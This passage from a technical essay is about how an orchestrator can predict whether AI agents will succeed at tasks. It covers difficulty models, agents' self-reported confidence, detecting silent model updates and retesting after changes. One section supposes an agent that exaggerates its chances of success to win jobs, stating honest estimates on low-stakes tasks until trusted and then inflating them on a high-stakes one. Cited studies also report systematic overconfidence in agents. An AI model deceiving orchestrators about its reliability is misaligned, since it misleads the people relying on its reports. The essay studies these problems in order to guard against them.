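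The table shows the AUC on tasks withheld from training. The second row uses only rubric ratings of the task description and the program's files.

| Prediction based on | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Description and files | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| All ratings and embeddings | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
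| Rasch fit that has seen all the results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

When the model uses every feature, its AUC on SWE-bench Verified is 0.84, a little over halfway between the AUC from the agents' averages and the AUC from the Rasch fit. The Rasch fit is an upper limit for this kind of model, not a realistic target.

An orchestrator rarely has every feature. The embeddings and some of the ratings draw on the reference solution, and other ratings draw on the tests used to grade the answer. Both come with a benchmark, but an orchestrator with a real bug usually has neither, so the second row is closer to what it could achieve. The predictions in that row keep most of the improvement on SWE-bench Verified and Pro, and on Terminal-Bench they do as well as those using the full set. On GSO, they do no better than the agents' averages, perhaps because the description specifies what to speed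 up but not how hard the speed-up will be to find.

As in Krsteski and Meyer's data, part of the AUC in every row comes from distinguishing stronger agents from weaker ones. The AUC should therefore be lower than the table reports when an orchestrator has only one agent and must decide which tasks to give it.

Because the model assigns each agent a single ability, it can't show that A is better at edits and B at payments. But it can help an orchestrator decide whether a task is too hard to delegate or easy enough for a cheaper agent.

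Predictions were worse for an entirely new benchmark. When Ge and colleagues trained the model on three benchmarks and tested it on a fourth, predictions from the rubric ratings had an AUC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 for the language models' average success rates. Embeddings did slightly worse than ratings, and combining the two didn't help. Ge and colleagues recommend using these predictions as a rough first estimate and refining them once some agents have attempted the new tasks.

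### Predicting how a new agent will do

Ge and colleagues also split each agent's ability into two parts, one for the language model (θₘ) and one for the scaffold (θₛ):

P = σ(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ).

If the data include GPT-5 in one scaffold and Claude in another, the formula can predict how GPT-5 would do in Claude's scaffold. For such new pairs, the AUC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench, compared with 0.852 and 0.839 when predicting from the share of other agents that solved each task. These figures are high partly because other agents had already attempted the tasks, so their difficulty was already known. The method can't make predictions for a language model or scaffold that is missing from the data, which rules out most newly released models.

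The evidence that the two abilities simply add up is weaker than it looks from the AUC. One alternative formula, in which an agent is only as good as the better of its two parts, gave an AUC of 0.937, against 0.939 for the sum, so the measure hardly distinguishes between them. Also, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once, so the estimate for each of those depends on a single language model's results.

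Scaffold abilities may not carry over between benchmarks either. Claude Code ranked 65th of the 72 because Claude Opus 4.5 did better on Terminal-Bench with several other scaffolds. On CORE-Bench Hard, the same model had done much better with Claude Code than with two alternatives. Ge and colleagues warn that model and scaffold abilities may stop being independent as companies train more models alongside their own scaffolds.

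An adaptive test can also start from the predicted ability, using a normal prior centred on θₘ + θₛ with a width based on how far such predictions have been wrong for other agents. The test then repeatedly selects the task whose predicted success rate p is closest to 50 per cent, which maximises p(1 − p), and updates the ability estimate after each outcome.

Before an agent had attempted any tasks, the prediction was off by an average of 0.79 log-odds units across 30 held-out agents. With a vague prior and randomly chosen tasks, it took about ten tasks to reach the same accuracy. After about 40 tasks, the starting point no longer mattered.

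An error of 0.79 is still large, since it could turn a true success rate of 50 per cent into a prediction of 69 per cent. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350 to $500 for a full run of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so skipping ten of them saves at most $10. Skipping ten tests would be more valuable where each one takes an expert an afternoon to check.

### Ranking tasks and calibrating probabilities

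Deciding whether to delegate a task requires both good ranking and good calibration. A high AUC doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are right, as the example of halving them showed. A predictor can also be perfectly calibrated without ranking tasks at all, for example by giving every task a probability of 0.5 when the agent succeeds at half of them.

Ge and colleagues report only the AUC, so the calibration of their predictions is unknown. The predictions are probably overconfident, because the method treats each predicted difficulty as exact even though the features explain only part of the variation in difficulty. An orchestrator could correct for this by measuring the errors in predicted difficulty on withheld tasks and averaging the predicted probability of success over errors of that size.

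An earlier example had an agent whose ability was 2 units above the average difficulty of payments, and payments whose difficulties had a standard deviation of 2. Without any features, the orchestrator's forecast for every payment was 0.78. Suppose features now explain half the variance in difficulty. The typical error falls from 2 to 1.41, and the forecast depends on the payment:

| Predicted difficulty | Forecast if exact | Forecast averaged over the error |
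| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 units below average | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 units above average | 0.65 | 0.61 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the orchestrator can now delegate the first two kinds of payment and withhold the third. Without the features, it would have withheld them all. But if its threshold were 0.85 and it treated the predicted difficulties as exact, it would wrongly delegate the payments of average difficulty.

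### Scales that describe any task

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes scales meant for tasks of any kind, whereas the rubric of Ge and colleagues is about code. Its method, ADeLe, uses 18 rubrics to rate how much a task demands of different abilities and kinds of knowledge, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. A story that tests whether the reader understands a character's mistaken belief might score 4 for reasoning about other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Microsoft's *ADeLe* presents the method as a way to link a model's results on new tasks to the model's strengths and weaknesses.

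Two of the 18 scales measure features that make a task harder without demanding more ability. One is how unusual the task is, since a model may have memorised a familiar one, and the other is the task's volume. If a model gets a simple sum right 95 per cent of the time, it gets ten such sums in a row right only about 60 per cent of the time. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

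A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In their example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4. Higher abilities on the other scales don't make up for this, as they would in the additive model with several abilities.

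Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) for each language model to predict its success from the 19 numbers. They report both AUC and calibration error. To calculate calibration error, they grouped similar predictions, took the gap between the average prediction and the success rate in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

| Withheld questions | AUC | Calibration error |
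| --- | --- | --- |
| From tasks in the training data | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A calibration error of 0.02 means that stated probabilities were off by two percentage points on average, which is accurate enough for most delegation decisions. A language model trained directly on the question text matched the forest's AUC on familiar tasks, but on new tasks its AUC was 0.79 and its calibration error was 0.075. Its performance dropped sharply on new benchmarks. A few meaningful ratings seem to predict success on unfamiliar tasks better than patterns in the questions' wording do.

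These AUCs are calculated separately for each language model and then averaged, so none of the 0.75 comes from knowing which models are stronger. The 0.75 isn't directly comparable with the 0.70 to 0.74 that Ge and colleagues report for new benchmarks. Each model also has its own forest, so the predicted best model can change from task to task.

The drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and were the strongest in the study. AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. If so, adding harder questions would reduce the drop, but the questions would have to keep getting harder as models improve.

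An orchestrator can't yet assume that the results apply to agents. The benchmarks consist mostly of questions with a single answer, and the researchers acknowledge that few benchmarks test interaction or adaptive decisions. The scales don't cover problems such as a tool returning dates in a new format. Guessability probably contributes to the AUC on multiple-choice questions, but it is little help in predicting whether an agent will pay an invoice correctly. The method also needs a lot of data. Each forest learned from thousands of outcomes for one language model, while agent A's entire record has 500.

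### Asking the agent

Another possible feature is the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed. In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. But the agents' ability to tell successes from failures had improved only on the airline tasks, and on GAIA some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones.

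An agent's calibration can improve even if it gets no better at telling which tasks it will solve. For example, an agent that always states 85 per cent confidence becomes much better calibrated if its success rate rises from 40 to 80 per cent. Errors in a benchmark can also distort measured calibration. Calibration improved markedly when the team removed the airline tasks with errors, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that solved the task look overconfident.

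An agent's confidence after an attempt can help the orchestrator decide whether to check the result, but it comes too late for choosing an agent. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' estimates of the chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded 22 per cent of the time. Although agents had less information before the task, their estimates then tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates from an ordinary review of the finished work, but the difference wasn't always significant. The best-calibrated estimates came from asking the agent to look for bugs in the work.

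*Blind Spots* (2026) also asked language models to estimate their chances of success on command-line tasks from the descriptions alone, before attempting them. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but not by enough to match the drop in their success rates.

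These differences make raw confidence a poor way to choose between agents. Suppose one agent succeeds at 60 per cent of tasks and overstates its chances by 13 points, while another succeeds at 40 per cent and overstates them by 38. Their stated confidence will be 73 and 78 per cent, so an orchestrator that picks the agent with the higher figure will choose the worse one.

Agents can still be overconfident after making some progress on a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents halfway through long tasks stated an average confidence of 77 per cent, but only 31 per cent of the attempts succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65 per cent. Confidence early in a task only weakly predicted failure.

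*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that stated confidence is useful for ranking but needs recalibration before it can be read as a probability. The paper suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has already chosen, which would help explain why estimates made beforehand can be better.

To recalibrate, the orchestrator can put the stated confidence c into the regression like any other feature:

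log-odds of success = a + b · ln(c / (1 − c)).

The constant a corrects the agent's general overconfidence, and b measures how informative its stated confidence is, with 0 meaning not at all. Suppose an agent succeeds at 22 per cent of the tasks for which it claims a 77 per cent chance of success, and now claims 95 per cent for a new task. The corrected chance is 62 per cent if b is 1, 40 per cent if b is 0.5, and still 22 per cent if b is 0. The agent's average overconfidence isn't enough to determine b, so the orchestrator needs outcomes from tasks on which the agent stated different levels of confidence.

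Training can make an agent's stated confidence more informative. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched its outcomes. In text simulations of household tasks, the model learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without a drop in its success rate. It didn't get better at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would fail. The first ability is the one that helps an orchestrator decide whether to delegate. Results on a shopping benchmark were inconclusive because the model succeeded too rarely.

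### Agents that benefit from being chosen

The agents in these experiments were overconfident even though none of them could win a job by exaggerating. A provider that earns a fee for each job has a reason to inflate its agent's estimates further. Because it controls the scaffold's instructions, it could have the agent claim a 99 per cent chance of success on every task. The trust model of Soh and colleagues assumes that robots don't deceive anyone, which isn't a safe assumption in an open marketplace.

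The orchestrator doesn't have to trust the agent's stated chance of success, because the regression compares earlier statements with outcomes. If an agent always claims 99 per cent, its claims can't raise one task's forecast above another's. But a subtler agent could state its chances honestly on low-stakes tasks until the orchestrator relied on its statements, then exaggerate on a high-stakes one, much as a provider can use success at an easy skill to win work that needs a hard one.

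Another approach is to reward accurate confidence estimates. Rabanser and colleagues include the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. If an agent's true chance of success is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected squared error of 0.24, and stating 0.8 gives 0.28, so honesty produces the best expected score. But exaggerating adds only 0.04 to the expected error, and it wins the job if the orchestrator's threshold is 0.8. The provider will therefore exaggerate unless the penalty is large compared with the fee.

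The orchestrator could instead reward the provider for successes and penalize it for failures. Suppose the provider gains 1 for each success and loses 4 for each failure. It then gains an average of 5p − 4 from a job with success probability p, which is positive only if p is above 0.8, the orchestrator's own threshold. A provider that knows p therefore has no reason to accept a job the orchestrator wouldn't want it to have.

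The evidence on overconfidence suggests that many providers would misjudge p if they relied on their agents' own estimates. At a true success rate of 22 per cent, a provider would lose 2.9 per job on average, so it would soon have to improve its estimates or withdraw. Until then, its payments would compensate the orchestrator for the failures, as long as the provider couldn't avoid paying by registering again under another name. Requiring collateral in advance, as in the *AgentReputation* proposal, would prevent this but also exclude honest newcomers who can't afford the deposit.

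## What happens to the record when the model changes

All these methods learn from past outcomes, so they assume that the agent taking the next task is the same one that produced the record. But if an agent runs on another company's model, that company can replace the model or change the software around it while the agent keeps its name. Agent A's 500 outcomes would then describe a system that no longer exists.

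### Silent updates

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call a change to a deployed AI system silent if it alters the behaviour that users see but the provider publishes nothing that ties the change to a named version and a date. They distinguish three layers:

- The model layer consists of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A provider may retrain them, or store them at lower precision to save money (quantization).
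- The system layer covers the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt), safety filters, tools, document retrieval, the routing of requests, and the computation allowed per request.
- The surface layer is where users meet the system. A company's chatbot may run a different version from its API, the interface through which other programs call the model.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the inference software, which runs the model on the provider's chips, can change too. They also describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the Grok model with an altered system prompt. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

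Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models on 29 questions, mostly about how well they document versions and changes. The mean score was 16.4 out of 37 (44 per cent), with a range from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| Offer dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Document names that stay fixed to one version | 5 |
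| Publish a central map from aliases to dated versions | 2 |
| Name the exact version tested in a safety evaluation | 1 |
| Let an outsider tie a response to the evaluated version | 0 |

An alias is a name, such as "gpt-5", that a provider can reassign from one model version to the next. DeepSeek used the alias "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. An orchestrator that recorded outcomes under that alias could have mixed results from ten models in one record. Release notes help only partly, because eight of the nine companies publish them but at most four report changes in the behaviour of existing versions.

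One researcher assigned all the scores and a co-author checked the evidence for them, so a difference of a few points between companies means little. The scorecard also measures disclosure rather than stability, and a company that discloses little may rarely change anything.

The simplest precaution is to request a fixed version instead of an alias, and store the version, host and date with every outcome. The host matters because companies may serve the same model differently. Azure runs OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't use, and Together AI discloses the precision at which it runs one open model, while Groq doesn't. Amazon Bedrock also listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API.

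Even when a version name is fixed, customers have to trust the provider that the model behind it hasn't changed. Setting the temperature to zero makes replies less random but doesn't keep the same version in service. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, which lets customers verify that two deployments are identical. No other company in the sample offers an equivalent.

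### Detecting a change from log probabilities

If the provider won't announce changes, the orchestrator can look for them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues developed a very cheap method called log-probability tracking. A language model gives every possible token a probability before it writes each one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities (−0.69 for a token with a 50 per cent chance).

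These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output with its log probabilities. Collect, say, ten replies from before the suspected change and ten from after it.
2. List every token that appears in any reply. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply, because the true value can't be higher.
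3. Average each token's log probability over the earlier replies (āᵢ) and over the later ones (b̄ᵢ). With m tokens, calculate S = (1/m) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.
4. Shuffle the 20 replies into two random groups of ten, many times over, and recalculate S each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.4 and −2.9 before and −0.7, −1.1 and −3.3 after. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so S is 0.3. If only four shuffles in 1,000 produce a value that large, ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to explain the change.

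To test the method, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by retraining them, deleting weights or adding noise. The AUC, the chance that an altered model produces a larger S than an unaltered one, was 0.915. Comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions gave an AUC of 0.878, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the method's main advantage is its lower price. At GPT-4.1's rates, hourly monitoring costs $0.14 a year with the single letter and $332 with the algebra questions. The $0.14 covers one request an hour, so collecting ten replies after a change takes ten hours.

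Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each a provider's service for one model) from ten providers for over four months. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes involved models with publicly available weights.

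Nobody confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers didn't answer and two declined to give details, though one of these added that it makes changes regularly. The numbers of false alarms and missed changes are therefore unknown. If all 37 were real and none were missed, the rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrived at random at that rate, about 35 per cent of records collected over six months would span at least one. The rate varied by provider, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, where the team observed 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years.

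### Detecting a change from output text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for detecting changes to a model. It needs only the text of the reply, which is useful because only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. B3IT uses prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts the first token varies. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same first token every time.

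The program finds such prompts by sending many short random ones three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. It samples five of them 50 times each as a reference. Each later test takes three more replies per prompt and compares them with the reference.

A single prompt would produce too many false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three replies from an unchanged model will all match 25 per cent of the time, which looks like a broken tie. With five independent prompts, the chance that all of them give a false alarm is about one in a thousand, so B3IT averages the differences over the prompts. It will hardly ever miss a broken tie, because 50 reference replies will almost certainly include both tokens.

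B3IT detected altered versions of nine open models with an AUC of 0.90, and its hourly tests cost $2.20 a year. Another text-only method reached 0.88 at $67 a year. A search of 131 endpoints found tied prompts on 73 to 78 per cent of them. The search failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token isn't visible.

Chauvin and colleagues tested 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirms one, in which the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. A difference had to persist for at least four days to count as a lasting change, so an orchestrator that used this criterion could delegate many tasks before learning of a change.

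Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use ordinary prompts that stay the same for every endpoint. Their program, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests and converts each reply into an embedding. For each prompt, it then calculates the energy distance between the old replies X and the new ones Y:

E = 2 · avg‖X − Y‖ − avg‖X − X′‖ − avg‖Y − Y′‖.

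The first term measures how far old replies are from new ones, and the other two subtract the ordinary variation within each set. A shuffling test like the one above gives a p-value. The program combines the evidence from successive tests, so a small difference can eventually trigger an alarm.

In controlled trials, the first test after a change detected a new model family, a new model version, new inference software or lower precision. Detecting a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 tests.

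| | Log-probability tracking | B3IT | Behavioural fingerprints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs from the API | Log probabilities | Text | Text |
| Requests | 1 an hour | 15 per test | 800 per test |
| Result in controlled trials | AUC 0.92 | AUC 0.90 | Four of five changes found at the next test |
| Annual cost | $0.14 | $2.20 with hourly tests | Not reported |

The results in the third row aren't directly comparable because the trials used different models and changes. B3IT costs about 15 times as much as log-probability tracking because it sends 15 times as many requests. Leshin and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for the fingerprints, although each change in the trials triggered exactly one alarm.

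All three methods test a model endpoint. If a provider sells the whole agent as one service, the orchestrator may be unable to send "x" directly to the model inside. And if the provider alters a tool that the agent uses, testing the model won't reveal the change.

### Changed outputs and changed success

These methods detect that outputs differ, but not whether the agent now succeeds more or less often, or on which skills. B3IT distinguished a model retrained on a single example from the original with an AUC of 0.87, yet one example would hardly affect whether an agent can pay invoices. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text, since the probabilities had stayed the same.

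An agent's success rate can also fall without any change in the first token. For example, a provider might shorten long replies at busy times, or a fault might affect only some requests. In 2025, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. If each request had an independent 16 per cent chance of reaching a faulty server, an agent that calls the model ten times per task would reach one at least once in 83 per cent of its tasks.

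In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several months apart and found substantial shifts in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. The versions were openly different, so the study wasn't evidence of silent updates. A change in behaviour also doesn't always mean a loss of capability. Suppose a new version adds formatting marks around the code it writes. A scaffold that accepts only bare code will then fail every time, even if the model programs as well as before. The orchestrator should count these as failures, because reliability is a property of the whole agent, but a small repair to the scaffold could restore the old success rate.

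Discarding the record after every alarm would be wasteful, and on some endpoints it would leave almost no record to use. When Leshin and colleagues monitored one open model in November 2025, nearly every test of the version hosted by DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while tests of the developer's own endpoint never did. An alarm is a good reason to retest the agent, and the retests can show how far the old outcomes still apply.

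### What to do with the old outcomes

Suppose an agent succeeded at 90 of 100 tasks before a change and at 6 of 10 similar tasks after it. The orchestrator can count each old outcome as a fraction d of a new one. With a uniform prior, the Beta estimate becomes

(1 + 90d + 6) / (2 + 100d + 10).

| Treatment of old outcomes | d | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep them all | 1 | 0.87 | 0.80 to 0.92 |
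| Count each as one fifth | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.63 to 0.90 |
| Start afresh | 0 | 0.58 | 0.31 to 0.83 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the orchestrator would delegate only if it kept the whole record. Keeping it all assumes that the change didn't affect success. If that were true, the chance of six or fewer successes in ten would be only about 2 per cent, so the assumption looks doubtful. Starting afresh assumes that the old record is irrelevant to the new version. This is usually too pessimistic, because an agent that used to succeed 90 per cent of the time is more likely to be good after an update than one that used to fail 90 per cent of the time.

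Counting old outcomes at one fifth assumes that the success rate has probably moved, but not far. If updates typically move it by δ, and the old rate was p, then n old outcomes are worth about

p(1 − p) / ( p(1 − p)/n + δ² )

new ones. For p = 0.9 and n = 100, a value of 20 corresponds to δ = 0.06, or typical shifts of six percentage points. With 1,000 old outcomes and the same δ, the formula gives 24, whereas a fixed discount of one fifth would give 200, so the old record needs a limit on its total weight, just as borrowed evidence did.

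Another weakness of the discounted estimate of 0.78 is that it is a compromise between two differing records, when the agent's true success rate may well be close to one of them. The orchestrator can instead use the new outcomes to decide how much to trust the old ones. Suppose it starts by assuming that an update is equally likely to leave the success rate unchanged or to replace it with a completely unknown one. Six successes in ten are about five times as probable if the rate was replaced, so the probability that nothing changed falls to 17 per cent. Weighting the estimates of 0.87 and 0.58 accordingly gives 0.63. With nine successes, the probability that nothing changed would have risen to 80 per cent and the estimate would have been 0.88. The result depends on the even starting odds, which an orchestrator could replace with the share of earlier updates that changed the success rate.

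A forgetting factor, like the one in RAPS, partly protects against undetected changes, but it also discards useful evidence about stable agents.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that judging a new system by the old one's record can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. This matters for AI models because providers usually present a new model as an improvement, so the old record may seem like a cautious estimate of its reliability.

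An orchestrator that applies its beliefs about an old agent to the replacement can underestimate the new agent's failure rate, even if the update could only have helped. Suppose the old agent's failure rate was equally likely to be 1 or 50 per cent, and the orchestrator assumes the same of the new one. After the new agent passes five tests in a row, the orchestrator expects a failure rate of 2.6 per cent, because an agent that fails half the time would rarely pass all five. But suppose the update would have cut a 50 per cent failure rate to 20 per cent and left a 1 per cent rate unchanged. The expected failure rate after the same five successes is then 5.9 per cent, because an agent that fails 20 per cent of the time is much more likely to pass all five tests, so the successes do less to rule it out.

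Littlewood and colleagues also calculated how high the expected failure rate could be when the assessor isn't certain that the new system is better. In one example, the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse. Without any tests of the new system, its expected failure rate could be as high as 11 per cent, because these beliefs don't limit how often it fails if it is worse than the old one. Ten tests without a failure reduce this worst case to 0.5 per cent, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.1 per cent. Further tests hardly help, because the assessor's beliefs are consistent with both systems failing once in 1,000 uses.

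The examples come from safety systems that almost never fail, and the tests contain no failures, so the numbers don't apply to agents that fail at one task in ten. But the first ten tests make by far the largest difference, which is a good reason to retest an agent before relying on its predecessor's record.

Safety engineers disagree about whether to use evidence from earlier versions at all. Salako, Strigini and Zhao explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (2021) that the international standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and the conditions of use were identical. They consider this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. In their view, the old evidence becomes only slightly less relevant, and the difficulty is quantifying how much less.

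*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that data from earlier versions of a machine-learning model are probably unusable for a reliability claim, because nobody can explain well enough how such models work. However, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work on self-driving cars that uses experience from before a change when data from after it are scarce.

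The stricter view is partly justified for language models. An engineer who fixes a bug in ordinary software can often identify which functions the fix might affect. Retraining, however, typically alters all of a model's weights, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that training in one domain can change a model's replies in others. A provider's claim that a model has improved overall is therefore weak evidence that it has improved at any particular skill.

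### Retesting each skill

The right discount may differ between skills, because an update can improve one and leave another alone. Suppose the provider changes agent A's model, and the orchestrator retests ten edits and ten payments:

| | Old record | Retest | Estimate from both | Estimate from retest alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edits | 380 of 400 | 9 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Payments | 40 of 100 | 8 of 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

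If A still succeeds at 95 per cent of edits, nine successes in ten are unsurprising, so the orchestrator can keep the old record for edits. If A still succeeded at only 40 per cent of payments, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of eight or more successes in ten, so the old payment outcomes deserve little weight. The retest estimate of 0.75 for payments is still below the threshold of 0.8, but it is close enough to justify more tests.

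A single score would have hidden the improvement. The retests together gave 17 successes in 20, or 0.85, and A's old score was 0.84. The two figures are close only because the retests contained a much larger share of payments.

Ten retests per skill are enough to notice large changes. If the orchestrator treats six or fewer successes as an alarm, a skill with an unchanged success rate of 0.90 will trigger it 1.3 per cent of the time, and a skill that has fallen to 0.60 will trigger it 62 per cent of the time. With 20 retests and an alarm at 14 or fewer, the chance of catching the same fall is 87 per cent. Small changes take many more retests to detect. Catching a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 with 80 per cent probability takes about 70, even with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. An orchestrator with a threshold close to the old success rate may therefore have to rebuild much of that skill's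 record.

Repeating tasks that the agent attempted before the change prevents differences in task difficulty from distorting the comparison. For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, a little over half the variance in outcomes came from chance differences between attempts at the same question. Repeating old questions would therefore take roughly half as many retests as using new ones, if the agent had attempted each old question once before.

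If the orchestrator knows which part of the agent changed, it may be able to keep more of the record. For example, if a provider replaces the model but keeps the scaffold, an orchestrator that estimated how much each contributes to the agent's ability can reuse its estimate for the scaffold, provided the new model works equally well with that scaffold.

### Earlier runs of an evolving agent

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied how well old results can support partial retesting of a real agent. The agent answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month, and its developers repeatedly change its model, instructions and tools. A full test has 519 questions and takes about three hours. She and Lin used the first 287 of 574 runs, which spanned 52 days, to set up several shortcuts and the other 287 to check how closely each reproduced the full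 pass rate.

| Shortcut | Questions run | Average error in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random questions | 200 | 1.79 |
| Fixed set covering the range of difficulty | 200 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive choice, one ability per run | 200 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive choice, several abilities per run | 200 | 1.03 |
| Old verdicts reused for stable questions | about 200 | 4.62 |

The last shortcut assumes that the agent will repeat its usual result on any question it has consistently passed or consistently failed in most recent runs. This was much less accurate than ignoring the old results and choosing 200 questions at random, but it ranked the runs about as well, with a rank correlation of 0.963 against 0.957. This suggests that the outdated results shifted the scores of different runs by similar amounts. The shortcut might be good enough for a developer who only wants to know which of two configurations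 is better, but an orchestrator with a threshold to meet needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

The more accurate shortcuts use old results to estimate how difficult the questions are, and new answers to estimate the current agent's ability. When the agent changes, question difficulty seems to change less than the agent's success rate. She and Lin applied the fixed set of questions, without adjustment, to 299 runs of agents from five other families, with different tools and models. The average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.40 for the original agent. One day of earlier runs was also about as useful as four weeks for choosing the questions. When an agent changes, an orchestrator could therefore keep its difficulty estimates and re-estimate only the agent's ability.

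The developers adopted the fixed set, although adaptive choice with several abilities was more accurate. A fixed set is simpler to run, and repeating the same questions shows which ones the agent has started to fail. She and Lin recommend recalibrating after any material change to the model, instructions or tools, and running the full test from time to time.

The study covers one company's benchmark, over a period in which the agent was fairly mature and probably changed little from day to day. A larger change might alter the relative difficulty of the questions more. The study also measures errors in the overall pass rate, not how often a shortcut would miss a decline in one skill. If a skill accounts for 5 per cent of the questions and its success rate falls by 20 percentage points, the overall pass rate drops by one point, about the same as the best shortcut's average error. An orchestrator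 that relies on the agent for that skill would have to test the skill separately.
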